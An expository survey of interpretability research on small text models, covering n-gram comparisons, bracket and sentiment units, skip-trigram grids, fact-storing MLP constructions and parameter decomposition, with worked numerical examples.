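On the novel, counting sequences longer than about seven characters stops helping. The 20-character n-gram model takes up 3 GB, while the largest networks take up 11 MB. The comparison may favor the LSTM slightly, because the n-gram model used a smoothing method meant for words. Still, counting can achieve most of the drop from 3.46 bits to 1.56, and counts also explain much of what transformers do.

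The LSTM's advantage was largest on characters that depend on something far back. In the kernel code these were brackets and whitespace, and in the novel the line break, which comes about every 70 characters. The clearest case is the kernel's closing brace. When its opening brace was at most 20 characters back, the LSTM did only slightly better than the counts. Its advantage grew until the distance reached about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. A perfect bracket cell wouldn't produce that decline, so either the cells gradually lose what they store or the rest of the network gives them less weight as the distance grows.

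### The errors that remained

For the novel, Karpathy and colleagues counted a character as an error if the network had given it a probability below 0.5. Their best LSTM made about 140,000 errors on 330,000 characters, or 42%. They then removed the errors one cause at a time:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Counts of the last one to nine characters would have been enough | 18% |
| The same string had appeared recently | 6% |
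| The word was rare or absent in the training text | 9% |
| The character followed a space, quotation mark or line break | 37% |
| Everything else | 30% |

The order matters because an error with two causes is counted under whichever comes first. The second row reflects the network's peculiar weakness with repeated names. If it failed to predict a name the first time, it nearly always failed on the same letters when the name came up again a few words later. Transformers can avoid this with attention heads that copy from earlier text.

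The smallest LSTM, with about 50,000 weights, made 44,000 more errors than the best one. About 36,000 of those extra errors were in the first category, so having 26 times as many weights mostly improved the network's predictions of short patterns. Karpathy and colleagues thought further progress might need new architectures and not just bigger networks, but networks with at most 1.3 million weights are limited evidence for that. The breakdown is still useful for deciding which behaviours to explain first, although it doesn't connect any kind of error to particular cells.

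### A bracket rule with exceptions

Two years before Karpathy's paper, Hermans and Schrauwen's *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) reported bracket tracking in networks trained on Wikipedia, and it described the tracking's failures more carefully than the later paper did. Hermans and Schrauwen trained three recurrent networks without gates, each with about 4.9 million weights, on a 1.4-billion-character Wikipedia collection rather than enwik8. The one-layer network reached 1.610 bits per character. Of the two five-layer networks, the one in which only the top layer fed the output reached 1.541, and the one in which every layer did reached 1.557.

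The last design let Hermans and Schrauwen remove one layer's direct contribution to the output. Without the bottom layer's contribution, the network soon wrote long strings of rare symbols. Without the top layer's, it wrote word-length strings of plausible syllables. The researchers warn that one layer may raise a score while another lowers it, and removing either would then produce nonsense whatever its function. So the results may not mean that the bottom layer handles letter frequencies and the top layer handles words and phrases.

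They had better evidence about memory. They ran the network on two copies of a text that differed in one character and measured how long the internal states stayed different after it. The typo's effect faded quickly in the lower layers and slowly in the upper ones. In untrained networks the layers differed much less, so most of this difference between layers was learned.

On one parenthesis that ran for 296 characters, longer than any training sequence, the top layer raised the score for a closing parenthesis the whole way through. Elsewhere the tracking broke down:

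- If a sentence ended inside the parenthesis, the score dropped at the full stop. Full stops in abbreviations such as "e.g." had no such effect.
- If a parenthesis opened at the beginning of a sentence, the score never rose.
- The network couldn't handle one parenthesis inside another.

A more accurate label for this behaviour than "inside parentheses" is "inside a parenthesis that opened partway through a sentence, before that sentence ends". Someone who checked only typical cases would have chosen the simpler label and been right nearly every time. When Hermans and Schrauwen had the network continue text from an opening parenthesis, it failed to close the parenthesis in 12% of 2,000 attempts, compared with 28% for the one-layer network.

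### The sentiment neuron

The most famous unit in any character-level model tracks sentiment. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), by Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, describes a recurrent network with 4,096 units that learned to predict 82 million Amazon reviews byte by byte. The training data had no sentiment labels, yet one unit tended to be high in positive passages and low in negative ones. Using that unit alone, a simple classifier correctly labelled 92.3% of film reviews from another website, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value while the network was generating text, it produced positive or negative reviews respectively.

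That last experiment is better evidence than a coloured picture, because it changed what the network did. But it doesn't show that sentiment is stored only in that unit. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs and found that accuracy barely fell, and sometimes rose. A classifier using 100 randomly chosen units did better than one using only the sentiment neuron. They also found that the network's final state depended heavily on how a text ended, so a few closing words could distort the reading.

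The unit is therefore a convenient place to read sentiment, but many other units carry it too. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from a classifier, not from the network, so they didn't measure how much the network depends on it to predict the next byte.

### Reading many units together

A picture of one unit can't show a quantity that is spread over dozens of units. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) instead trained a simple linear formula, called a diagnostic classifier, to read a chosen quantity from the network's whole state. If the formula succeeds on new inputs, the state contains that quantity somewhere.

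They tried it on a GRU with only 15 units that reads arithmetic in words, such as "five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)", and gives the answer. The network might work out the inner brackets first and store partial results, or it might keep a running total and track whether to add or subtract the next number. After the word "three", the network should hold −1 if it uses the first method and 6 if it uses the second. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the classifiers' readings correlated at 0.95 with the correct running total and at 0.52 with the correct partial result.

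So the network seems to keep something like a running total, although the match was poor for expressions with brackets nested on the right. Looking at single units had been less helpful. Two units changed sharply whenever the network should have switched between adding and subtracting, but one had hardly any direct effect on the answer. Diagnostic classifiers can mislead in a similar way, because a quantity can be present in the state without the network using it, so a researcher still has to change the quantity and see whether the output changes.

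### A network with exact contributions

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, designed a character model that would be easier to take apart. Each character x has its own matrix W(x) and its own vector b(x), and reading a character updates the state by

hₜ = W(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

Another matrix R and vector r turn the state into a score for each possible next character:

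scores = R hₜ + r

Softmax then gives the probabilities and is the only nonlinear step. In an ordinary network, the whole calculation would then reduce to one matrix multiplication, but here the choice of matrix depends on the text. Without this switching, the network's loss was 3.1 bits per character, hardly better than looking at single letters.

Because everything before the softmax is addition and multiplication, the scores split into one part for each past character. The part that comes from character s is

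R W(xₜ) W(xₜ₋₁) … W(xₛ₊₁) b(xₛ)

To take an invented case, suppose the alphabet is just "a" and "b", and the state is a single number that starts at 0. Reading "a" halves the state and adds 1. Reading "b" doubles it and subtracts 1. On the text "aab", the state goes to 1, then 1.5, then 2. It splits up as follows:

| Character | Starts as | Later characters multiply it by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
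| First "a" | 1 | 0.5, then 2 | 1 |
| Second "a" | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "b" | −1 | nothing | −1 |
| **Total** | | | **2** |

If the score for "a" is the state itself and the score for "b" is always 0, the network gives "a" a probability of 0.88. Without the first "a", the score would be 1 and the probability 0.73. The second "a" contributes 2 whatever came before it, whereas in an LSTM a character's effect depends on the network's state when it reads the character.

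The version that Foerster and colleagues trained on text8 has a state of 216 numbers and about 1.27 million weights. After the text "annual reve", the network predicts an "n", for "revenue". Without the contributions of the letters in "annual", it predicts an "r", for "reverse".

On text8, this openness cost nothing at the largest size and a little at the smaller ones. These are the losses in bits per character:

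| Weights | Input-switched network | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1.92 | 1.85 | 1.83 |
| 320,000 | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| 1.28 million | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

The gap in compression between the network and an LSTM was much larger on the Billion Word Benchmark, which has capitals, punctuation and other symbols. The network reached 1.36 bits per character with 41 million weights, while an LSTM with 44 million reached 1.1. One likely reason is that every symbol needs its own matrix. For the 205 byte values in enwik8, a state of 216 numbers would take about 9.6 million weights. Keeping to 1.27 million weights would shrink the state to fewer than 80 numbers.

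### Why exact contributions fall short of an explanation

At the hundredth character of a text, the method gives 100 contributions to each of 27 scores. These 2,700 numbers are correct, but they apply to only one prediction, and they all change at the next character.

They also don't explain why "annual" favours "n". The contributions of its letters reach the prediction through the matrices for the space and for "r", "e", "v" and "e". Any five characters can come in between, so there are about 14 million products of this length, and each matrix has 46,656 entries. The decomposition makes any one of these products easy to calculate, but it doesn't provide a rule that covers them all.

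Even the word "contribution" can mislead. Foerster and colleagues kept only the contribution of the space before the current word and set the others to zero. The network still needed less than 1 bit per character once it was more than three letters into the word. The space's contribution can predict later letters this well because it has passed through the matrices of all the letters since the space, so it carries information about them too.

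Some parts of the network do have simple meanings. The vector r alone gives roughly the frequency of each letter, and adding the contribution of the latest character gives a good approximation of how often each letter follows that character. The best-explained part of the network therefore gives information that a table of counts already provides. Contributions fade quickly over the first ten characters or so and then more slowly, and predictions improve little with more than ten characters of history.

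Foerster and colleagues fully explained a smaller version, with a state of 35 numbers, that counts how many round and square brackets are open, up to five of each. In a suitable coordinate system, each count is a row of zeros with a single 1. The matrix for an opening square bracket moves the square-bracket 1 along by one place and leaves the round-bracket count unchanged. Eleven of the 35 dimensions have no noticeable effect. The same design would work for more kinds of bracket. But the researchers found the coordinates by looking for counts, which they knew had to be there, and nobody knows what to look for in the 216 dimensions of the text8 network.

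### Word-like units in byte-level transformers

More recent work on byte-level models has moved from single units to whole layers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, studied a model with a billion weights and 28 layers that reads raw bytes. Its losses are as uneven as those from 2015, with a loss below 0.1 bits on about 57% of bytes and above 4 bits on 7%. The high-loss bytes cluster near the boundaries of word-like pieces.

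Wang and colleagues tested how the model groups bytes by having it copy phrases such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily" with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the original words, and the model returned to the same position while predicting several bytes in a row. The model seems to collect a word's information near its last byte and read it from there. But the evidence is limited to ten phrases made only of five-letter words, and the attention maps average over all the heads in a layer.

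In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether later layers need every byte. They used a smaller model to mark hard-to-predict bytes as the beginnings of new pieces, which averaged about four bytes long. In layers 21 to 27, they replaced each piece with the average of its vectors, then added the layers' updates back to the individual bytes. The model kept nearly all its performance without retraining. The same treatment badly damaged a model that reads ordinary tokens, and also damaged the byte model when the averaging began in much earlier layers.

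So a quarter of the layers can work on word-like pieces. They may not normally do so, because a layer may still function when given averaged vectors, even if it had never used anything like them before. The model also starts with learned vectors for short sequences of bytes, similar to the hash tables in Parameter Golf, so some of the grouping happens before the first layer.

Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, asked which layers need to see single bytes. They trained 12-layer models with about 100 million weights. In the middle ten layers of some models, they restricted attention, the MLPs or both to one position per word. They then trained the models on spelling tasks, such as inserting or swapping letters, either alone or as 1% of a mixture with ordinary text. These are the scores in percent:

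| Middle ten layers | Spelling, trained alone | Spelling, in the mixture | General language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLPs on bytes | 94.0 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| Only attention on bytes | 64.0 | 23.9 | 39.7 |
| Only MLPs on bytes | 1.4 | 3.8 | 39.2 |
| Neither on bytes | 0.0 | 0.2 | 39.8 |

Edman and Fraser trained separate models with and without byte-level attention. The models without it could barely manipulate letters but scored about the same on general language tests. That makes sense, because only attention can move a letter from one position to another. Since they didn't remove attention from a trained model, their results show what each design can learn but not which parts a given byte model relies on.

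The results of the two studies also seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues could merge bytes in late layers with almost no loss in performance, even on spelling tasks. Edman and Fraser's most similar 12-layer design, which had five byte layers, six word layers and a final byte layer, scored only 16.6% on spelling alone. Size probably explains much of the difference. With 24 layers in the same arrangement, the score rose to 91.7%, compared with 97.5% for a model that used bytes throughout. A byte-level mechanism that looks essential in a 12-layer network may therefore be much easier to replace in a deeper one.

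## Rebuilding a text model from counts, rules and stored facts

Labelling units one at a time leaves most of a network unexplained, and it is hard to tell how much. Another approach is to write a human-readable predictor from counts, rules and lists of facts, and measure how much of the network's behaviour it reproduces.

### The tables in a one-layer transformer

A transformer without any layers reduces to one grid of current and next tokens. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weights of the next simplest kind, which has one layer of attention heads and no MLP, and got more grids of the same sort. The score of each possible next token is a sum of separate contributions, one straight from the current token and one from each head. Each head has two grids:

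- The attention grid gives a score for every pair of a current token and an earlier token. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights.
- The output grid gives the amount by which each earlier token would raise or lower the score of each next token if the head attended to nothing else.

Combining an entry from each grid gives a pattern of three tokens, such as "keep … in mind". Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram because other tokens can come between the first and second.

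In an example with invented numbers, the text so far is "keep the list in". The current token is "in", and the attention score is 3 for "keep" and 0 for each of the other three words. The weight on "keep" is e³ / (e³ + 3), or 0.87. If the output grid's entry for "keep" and "mind" is 4, the head adds 0.87 × 4, or about 3.5, to the score of "mind". This makes "mind" about 32 times as likely as before, relative to any word whose score the head doesn't change.

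Some of the largest entries in real models look odd at first. After "Israel", a "K" raises the score of "nes", because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. After " Ralph", an "R" raises the score of "alph", because the tokenizer splits the name into "R" and "alph" when no space precedes it. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copy earlier tokens.

Splitting each pattern between two grids also causes mistakes. If a head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it has to make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely too, because the attention grid doesn't involve the next word and the output grid doesn't involve the current one. Other heads or the bigram grid can partly correct this.

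The grids grow with the square of the vocabulary:

| Vocabulary | Entries in one grid |
|---|---|
| 205 byte values in enwik8 | 42,025 |
| 3,000 common words | 9 million |
| 50,000 tokens | 2.5 billion |

A byte-level model with four heads would have nine grids and about 378,000 entries, which a patient person could look through. A description of the model would also have to cover position, since some heads attend mainly to the previous token, whatever it is. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even one grid is too large for anyone to read. Elhage and colleagues say they understand such a model the way one understands a large database, because how it works is no mystery but it contains far too much to keep in mind.

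### What the grids hide

A one-layer transformer isn't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so attending more to one token means attending less to the rest. Suppose the Python keyword "def" also appears earlier in the text, with an attention score of 6, and its entries in the output grid are all zero. The weight on "keep" then falls from 0.87 to 0.05, and the boost to "mind" falls from 3.5 to 0.2. A head could learn to switch off its English phrases in program code this way, and you couldn't tell from the entries for "keep", "in" and "mind".

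Sometimes the grids are even more misleading. Suppose the only possible texts are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The last letter depends on the first two together, and knowing just one of them leaves T and F equally likely. No sum of skip-trigrams can predict it, but two heads can:

- The first head attends to B if there is one, and then adds nothing. Otherwise it attends to the second letter, and raises T for a C and F for a D.
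- The second head attends to A if there is one, and then adds nothing. Otherwise it raises F for a C and T for a D.

Someone reading the output grids would find "C … Q → T" in one head and "C … Q → F" in the other, and might conclude that the two cancel.

Skip-trigrams compete for attention, and the attention scores show which will win. This means nobody can interpret a skip-trigram's entry without knowing which other tokens are likely to be in the text. But a description based only on typical text may fail on unusual text. It is still unclear how much this matters in practice. Researchers who checked trained one-layer models reported, without giving figures, that bigrams and skip-trigrams described them fairly well but not excellently.

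### How well counts match a trained model's predictions

Larger transformers have too many interacting parts to be read this way, so Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, ignored the weights and compared the models' predictions with those of simple rules based on counts from the training text. Each rule looks at up to seven recent tokens and, for each one, keeps it, drops it or allows any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed exactly those words in training. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third counts what followed "the", then any one word, then "dog".

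There are several hundred such rules. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether the rule and the model had the same top choice. The table compares the results with those from using exact matches only and from ordinary backoff, which always uses the longest available match. The models had 160 million weights for TinyStories and 1.4 billion for Wikipedia.

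| Text | Tokens of context | Backoff | Best exact match | Best rule of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| TinyStories | 3 | 48.7% | 52.2% | 54.3% |
| TinyStories | 5 | 54.6% | 61.5% | 68.8% |
| TinyStories | 7 | 56.7% | 65.6% | 78.0% |
| Wikipedia | 7 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 65.0% |

With a slightly different measure of closeness, the best results rise to 79% and 68%, the figures in the paper's abstract.

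Only backoff could be run in place of the model. The other two columns use the model's own prediction to choose the rule. Specifying one of several hundred rules takes up to about nine bits, while the TinyStories model needs only 1.6 bits on average to encode the token itself. Many rules make the same prediction, so the choice carries less information than that, but it could still account for much of the 21-point gain over backoff. Nguyen states that the rules describe the predictions but don't explain them, because the method doesn't determine in advance which rule will fit.

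A rule can also agree with the model on the top choice but differ in the other probabilities. Matching the model's probabilities would require moving 27% of the best rule's total probability on TinyStories and 39% on Wikipedia. For backoff, the figures are 47% and 60%.

The tables are also very large. TinyStories has 480 million tokens, so counting sequences of up to eight tokens could produce as many as 3.8 billion rows, while the model has 160 million weights. The tables are far too long if an explanation has to be shorter than what it explains.

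Nguyen also found that when five training runs gave similar predictions for a context, some count-based rule usually matched them well, even if the context was rare. When the runs disagreed, no single rule could fit them all, so those predictions may be largely noise. During training, the model's predictions first moved closer to rules that use short contexts and then away from them, but they kept getting closer to rules that use six or seven tokens.

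### Finding the counts in the weights

A network may match the counts without storing anything like a table of them. Transformers can represent any n-gram model, but *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that simple counting methods learn n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities better than transformers do. *Attention with Markov* studies sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Single-layer transformers can learn the table of probabilities directly, but they often get stuck making predictions from each symbol's overall frequency. Deeper ones estimate the probabilities from the sequence they are reading, using induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and predict the symbol that followed it.

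Early in training, the link between counts and weights can be almost exact. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived formulas for the weights of an attention-only transformer after its first training steps. The output matrix is roughly proportional to

B(i, j) = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i) / V

where P(i) is how common word i is, P(j | i) is how often word j follows it, and V is the number of words in the vocabulary. So if "red" makes up 1% of the text and "ball" follows it 10% of the time, the entry with 3,000 words is 0.001 minus a tiny correction. The other matrices combine B with a table of which words tend to appear earlier in the same text. That table links "fish" with "pond" and "lake".

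The formulas were tested on a three-layer model trained on TinyStories. With a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between predicted and real weights (1 means the same direction) never fell below 0.998. With a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100.

However, the model had barely learned to predict text by then. Its loss had fallen from 8.00 nats per word, equivalent to choosing evenly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 210. In Pythia-1.4B, a language model with publicly released copies from throughout its training, Im and colleagues found the same match at first and then a gradual drift over the first 512 of 143,000 steps. The formulas are good evidence that training starts from counts, but they can't replace the weights of a finished model.

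Trained models still contain something close to a bigram table. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for small sets of weights that predict the next token from the current one alone when every other weight is set to zero. They kept the weights fixed and trained a switch between 0 and 1 for each one. The training objective rewarded matching the bigram probabilities and penalised keeping weights. During training, the switches moved towards 0 or 1.

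In models from 70 million to a billion weights, keeping more than about 10 million weights brought little improvement. The measure was the correlation between the bits each token costs under the small network and under true bigram counts:

| Network | Correlation with bigram counts |
|---|---|
| All of Pythia 1B | 0.632 |
| Best subnetwork of Pythia 1B | 0.987 |
| A subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights | 0.959 |

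That 0.17% is fewer than 1.8 million weights. Over 80% of them are in MLP layers, and the first MLP layer has the largest share. But the figure excludes the tables of token vectors at the input and output, which the search kept whole. These tables contain about 200 million numbers and much of the information needed to build a bigram table.

A search like this can also create the behaviour it is looking for. Chang and Bergen found bigram subnetworks even in models with random weights, especially when those models were given trained token vectors, although the match was worse. Their ablation results are better evidence. When they removed the bigram subnetwork from a trained model, its output became one common token repeated over and over. Removing equally many random weights from the same layers had almost no effect. The model clearly depends on the subnetwork's weights, but it may also use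 them for things other than bigrams.

### A story model as code and tables

Each of these studies covers part of a model. A more ambitious proposal is to rewrite an entire one- or two-layer TinyStories model as ordinary code, probably with many lookup tables. Even the one-layer model includes an MLP, so the grids for attention heads would cover only some of it. The proposal would describe each layer's activity with a list of features, then rewrite the connections between layers in terms of those features. Grids of features could be much smaller than grids of tokens. Using 300 features instead of 3,000 tokens would shrink a grid from 9 million entries to 90,000.

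Others have suggested changes that might make the rewriting easier. One is to train the model with weights of only −1, 0 and 1 and prune connections that don't matter on real stories. Another is to give the model three or four layers, so that it has at least one middle layer.

The main worry is that this work would produce thousands of lines of heuristics, such as that "time" follows "Once upon a" and that a character who appeared earlier will appear again. Such a list might teach nobody anything about a large model. The usual answer is that large models, and perhaps human minds, may also be collections of heuristics, in which case it would be useful to know what such a collection looks like.

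I̶n any case, a heap wouldn't be a failure.

Someone can check a long list of heuristics line by line as long as each line makes sense without the others. The main risk is entries like the one in the "def" example, which means one thing in a story and another in program code. If most of the heuristics depend on each other like that, the code will run but nobody will understand it. A good test of a rewritten model would therefore be to predict which stories will change when one line is deleted or edited.

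### Memorising random pairs

Any such rewrite would need tables of facts, and researchers still don't know how a trained MLP stores them. In 2026, a group of researchers set a public challenge to learn more about the simplest case, in which a network reads two tokens and has to give the right label. The pairs and labels are random, so the network has no rule to learn and can only memorise them.

They first trained many versions of a one-layer transformer to see which parts mattered. Adding an MLP let the network learn between 60% and 373% more facts. Attention was unnecessary, and in most versions the network did better if it just added a vector for the first token to a vector for the second. That left a very simple network:

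scores = U ReLU( E₁(a) + E₂(b) )

where a and b are the two tokens, E₁ and E₂ are tables of vectors, and U turns the neurons' activity into a score for each label. The number of facts a trained network can store grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights.

These counts measure how many facts the network learns in training, which may be fewer than it could store. One version with an MLP never learned more than 504 facts, but it got all 672 right when given weights copied from a similar network that had learned 672. Training seems to fall short partly because, when every neuron is off for a fact, there is no signal for how to correct the error.

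The challenge is to write the weights without training. Solving equations is allowed, but gradient descent and other general-purpose optimisers are not. Someone who understands how to store facts should be able to store as many as a trained network of the same size does.

The organisers' method gives each label a set of neurons that stay off whenever that label is correct. An active neuron lowers the score of every label whose set includes it, so the correct label scores zero and, ideally, every other label scores below zero. The networks that combine permutations use a similar method.

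Suppose a neuron belongs to the label "red", and the red pairs are AX, AY and BZ. A is the most common first token among them, so it gets −1. BZ doesn't contain A, so B and Z both get 0. All other tokens get +1. The neuron adds the two numbers and sets negative results to zero:

| First token | X (+1) | Y (+1) | Z (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (−1) | **0** | **0** | 0 |
| B (0) | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| C (+1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

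When the neuron is on, it lowers the score of "red". It is off for all three red pairs, in bold, and on for five of the other six. It is also off for the sixth, AZ, so another of red's neurons has to lower the score there.

If 90% of the answers have to be right, a trained network stores about 9.7 times as many facts as this method does at the same size. Training only the output weights U reduces this ratio to about 3.5. If every answer has to be right, the ratio for the fully hand-coded version is about 27 at one size, and it increases as the networks grow.

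AI agents soon found much better solutions. According to one of the organisers, these store about as many facts as trained networks and sometimes slightly more. The organisers had not published the solutions at that point, but they had already given the agents the harder goal of finding weights that also look like the trained ones.

### Two constructions from Stanford

Researchers at Stanford have studied a related problem, in which each fact links one vector, the key, to another, the value. The key might represent "France" and the value "Paris". An MLP stores the fact if its output for the key matches the correct value better than any other value.

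In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) build a fact-storing MLP in two parts. An encoder turns each key into a short code for its value, and a decoder expands the code to full length. The code can be short because the output only has to be closer to the right value than to the others. This design uses 5 to 150 times fewer weights than an earlier construction.

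They also defined a measure of how easy a set of values is to tell apart, based on the hardest pair. This measure predicts the MLP size needed, with an R² above 0.97, for both trained and constructed networks. This is one of the few results here that directly concern trained networks, although it covers only how much they can store, not how they store it.

Dugan and colleagues replaced the whole MLP in a one-layer transformer with another MLP that stored different facts. The transformer gave the new answers accurately, and its loss on tokens unrelated to the facts rose by only about 3%.

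A later construction, by Garcia, Liu and colleagues, in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, is simple enough to write out. For an input x, the neurons compute

φ(x) = (A x) ⊙ (G x)

where A and G are random matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The output matrix is an average over all F facts, with key kᵢ and value vᵢ:

B = (1/F) Σ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ

So for a query q, the MLP returns

B φ(q) = (1/F) Σ vᵢ ( φ(kᵢ) · φ(q) )

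The answer to a query is a mixture of all the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the query. With enough neurons, this similarity is approximately proportional to the square of the overlap between the key and query vectors. If the key for France has an overlap of 1 with itself, 0.3 with the key for Italy and 0.2 with the key for Japan, the answer for France is proportional to 1 × Paris + 0.09 × Rome + 0.04 × Tokyo. Paris has by far the largest weight here, but with enough facts the small terms can add up to a wrong answer.

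This MLP needs no training, and its capacity is within a factor of 6 to 10 of a trained MLP's. A version with an output matrix computed by least squares has a capacity within a factor of 3 of a trained MLP's inside a transformer block, where attention supplies only a noisy copy of the key.

These ratios are not comparable with the 9.7 in the challenge. The Stanford MLPs multiply pairs of neurons together, and in the simplest case their keys are spread evenly in all directions. In the challenge, pairs that share a token have similar inputs, which makes them harder to distinguish. The challenge's organisers tried adapting Dugan and colleagues' method. Early results beat both their hand-coded network and the one with trained output weights, but fell well short of the fully trained network.

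### Building a memory is not the same as explaining one

Even a construction that matches a trained network's capacity may work quite differently. The organisers of the challenge give an extreme example. If the network has one more neuron than there are input tokens, they can store every possible pair by giving each first token its own neuron. The first token switches off all the other neurons, and the second token sets the remaining one to a number that stands for the label. If that number is n, each label c can get the score

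2nc − c²

which is highest when c equals n. For n = 4, labels 3, 4 and 5 score 15, 16 and 15. The extra neuron is always on and supplies the −c² term. This works perfectly, and the organisers doubt that training would ever find it, because only two neurons are active for each fact.

Their main construction also differs from trained networks. It marks the correct label by switching neurons off, whereas trained networks seem to mark it with neurons that are on. Its input weights take only three values. In trained networks that store the same number of facts, the weights form three clusters, but these mostly blur together when the networks store as many facts as they can.

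The constructions show that an MLP can store facts efficiently without any hidden trick, but Garcia and colleagues still list how pretrained language models store facts as an open question. Finding facts in a trained network is a different skill from putting them there. The organisers say the use they care about most is taking a layer that contains both facts and general rules and working out which weights store facts and which implement rules. A network trained on half random pairs and half addition would be a good test, since the researcher knows the right division in advance.

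### Dividing a character model's bits

For a small character model trained on enwik8, a researcher can at least estimate how much of the performance each kind of knowledge could account for. The weights stay frozen, and all the scores come from held-out text. The researcher builds a readable predictor in four stages:

1. **Counts.** Use backoff with counts of up to about eight characters from the training text. Then add Nguyen's rules that drop or ignore characters, but choose the rule from the context alone, without looking at the network's prediction.
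2. **Rules.** Write short programs for behaviour that counts miss, such as remembering which brackets and tags are open.
3. **Copying.** Search the article so far for the last few characters, and predict whatever followed them before.
4. **Memory.** Add a table of particular facts from the training text, such as the capital of each country. The border with counts is arbitrary, so fix it beforehand, for example by treating any string found in fewer than ten training articles as a fact.

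A small set of mixing weights, fitted on validation text, combines the stages' predictions. At each stage the researcher records the number of table entries as well as the bits. The results might look like this (all the figures except the first are invented):

| Predictor | Bits per character | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds on 205 byte values | 7.68 | |
| Counts | 2.10 | 5.58 |
| Counts and rules | 1.95 | 0.15 |
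| Counts, rules and copying | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| All four | 1.65 | 0.10 |
| The network | 1.40 | 0.25 unexplained |

How much each stage saves depends on the order in which the stages are added. Suppose counts and copying without rules would score 1.88. Then adding copying before rules saves 0.22 for copying and 0.13 for rules, while the reverse order saves 0.20 for copying and 0.15 for rules. The averages are 0.21 for copying and 0.14 for rules. With counts always first, the other three stages can be added in six orders, but covering all six requires scoring only eight different mixtures.

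So far this divides up the text's predictability, and the network may get the same characters right in another way. After comparing the two sets of probabilities, the researcher should take the characters on which each stage helped most and test the network on those:

- For rules, ablate the units that seem to track brackets and see whether the network gets worse at closing them.
- For copying, change the earlier occurrence of a name and see whether the network predicts the changed version.
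- For memory, train a second network from the same seed on text in which some of the facts are different, say with Lyon as the capital of France.

If the second network predicts "Lyon" where the first predicts "Paris", the answer must come from the weights, because both networks are given the same text.

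## Splitting a small language model into simpler parts

Even when we know that "Paris" comes from the weights, it is hard to tell which weights produce it. Every matrix in a language model takes part in a huge range of predictions, so its individual entries mean little by themselves. Two recent projects address this problem. Goodfire rewrites the matrices of a trained language model as sums of much simpler ones. OpenAI trains a new model with nearly all of its weights held at zero, which leaves fewer connections to follow.

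### One matrix, many possible pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe Goodfire's method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD for short), which the company published in May 2026. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a vector. A rank-one piece, the simplest kind of matrix, measures how far its input x points along v and outputs u scaled by that amount, or u(v · x).

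Suppose a tiny matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the network only ever gives it two inputs: (1, 1) at an opening bracket and (1, −1) at a comma. These two pieces add up to the matrix:

| Input | Whole matrix | Piece A: reads (1, 1), writes (2, 2) | Piece B: reads (1, −1), writes (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), an opening bracket | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1), a comma | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

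Only A is active at a bracket, and only B at a comma. The matrix could also be validly split into its two columns, but both would be active on both inputs and neither would have a recognisable function. The weights alone give no reason to prefer A and B to the columns. The reason comes from how the network uses the matrix, so the method needs text as well as weights.

VPD can split the matrix into more pieces than it has rows or columns, so that each feature stored in superposition can have its own piece.

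### Removing pieces in every combination

Each piece has a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, at each position in the text. A g of 1 means the piece is necessary there, while a g of 0 means that removing all or part of it should leave the network's predictions unchanged. A separate transformer estimates g for each of 38,912 pieces at every position, using 27,648 activations per position from the original network.

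To check the estimates, the method multiplies each piece by a mask m, which can be anything from g to 1, and runs the network with the altered matrices. The predictions have to stay intact both when all the unimportant pieces are switched off together and when some of them stay fully or partly on.

The tiny matrix shows why. Suppose training produced two copies of piece A, one for brackets in program code and one for brackets in prose. A leftover piece equal to −A would then have to cancel the extra copy. Bushnaq and colleagues always include such a leftover piece and treat it as unimportant. At a bracket in code, the code copy alone gives the right output, (4, 4), so the split looks correct. But with the prose copy left on and the leftover switched off, the output is (8, 8), which reveals that the network never had separate pieces for the two kinds of bracket. Without this test, a method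 could invent a separate piece for every sentence in the training text and reproduce the network perfectly without explaining how it works.

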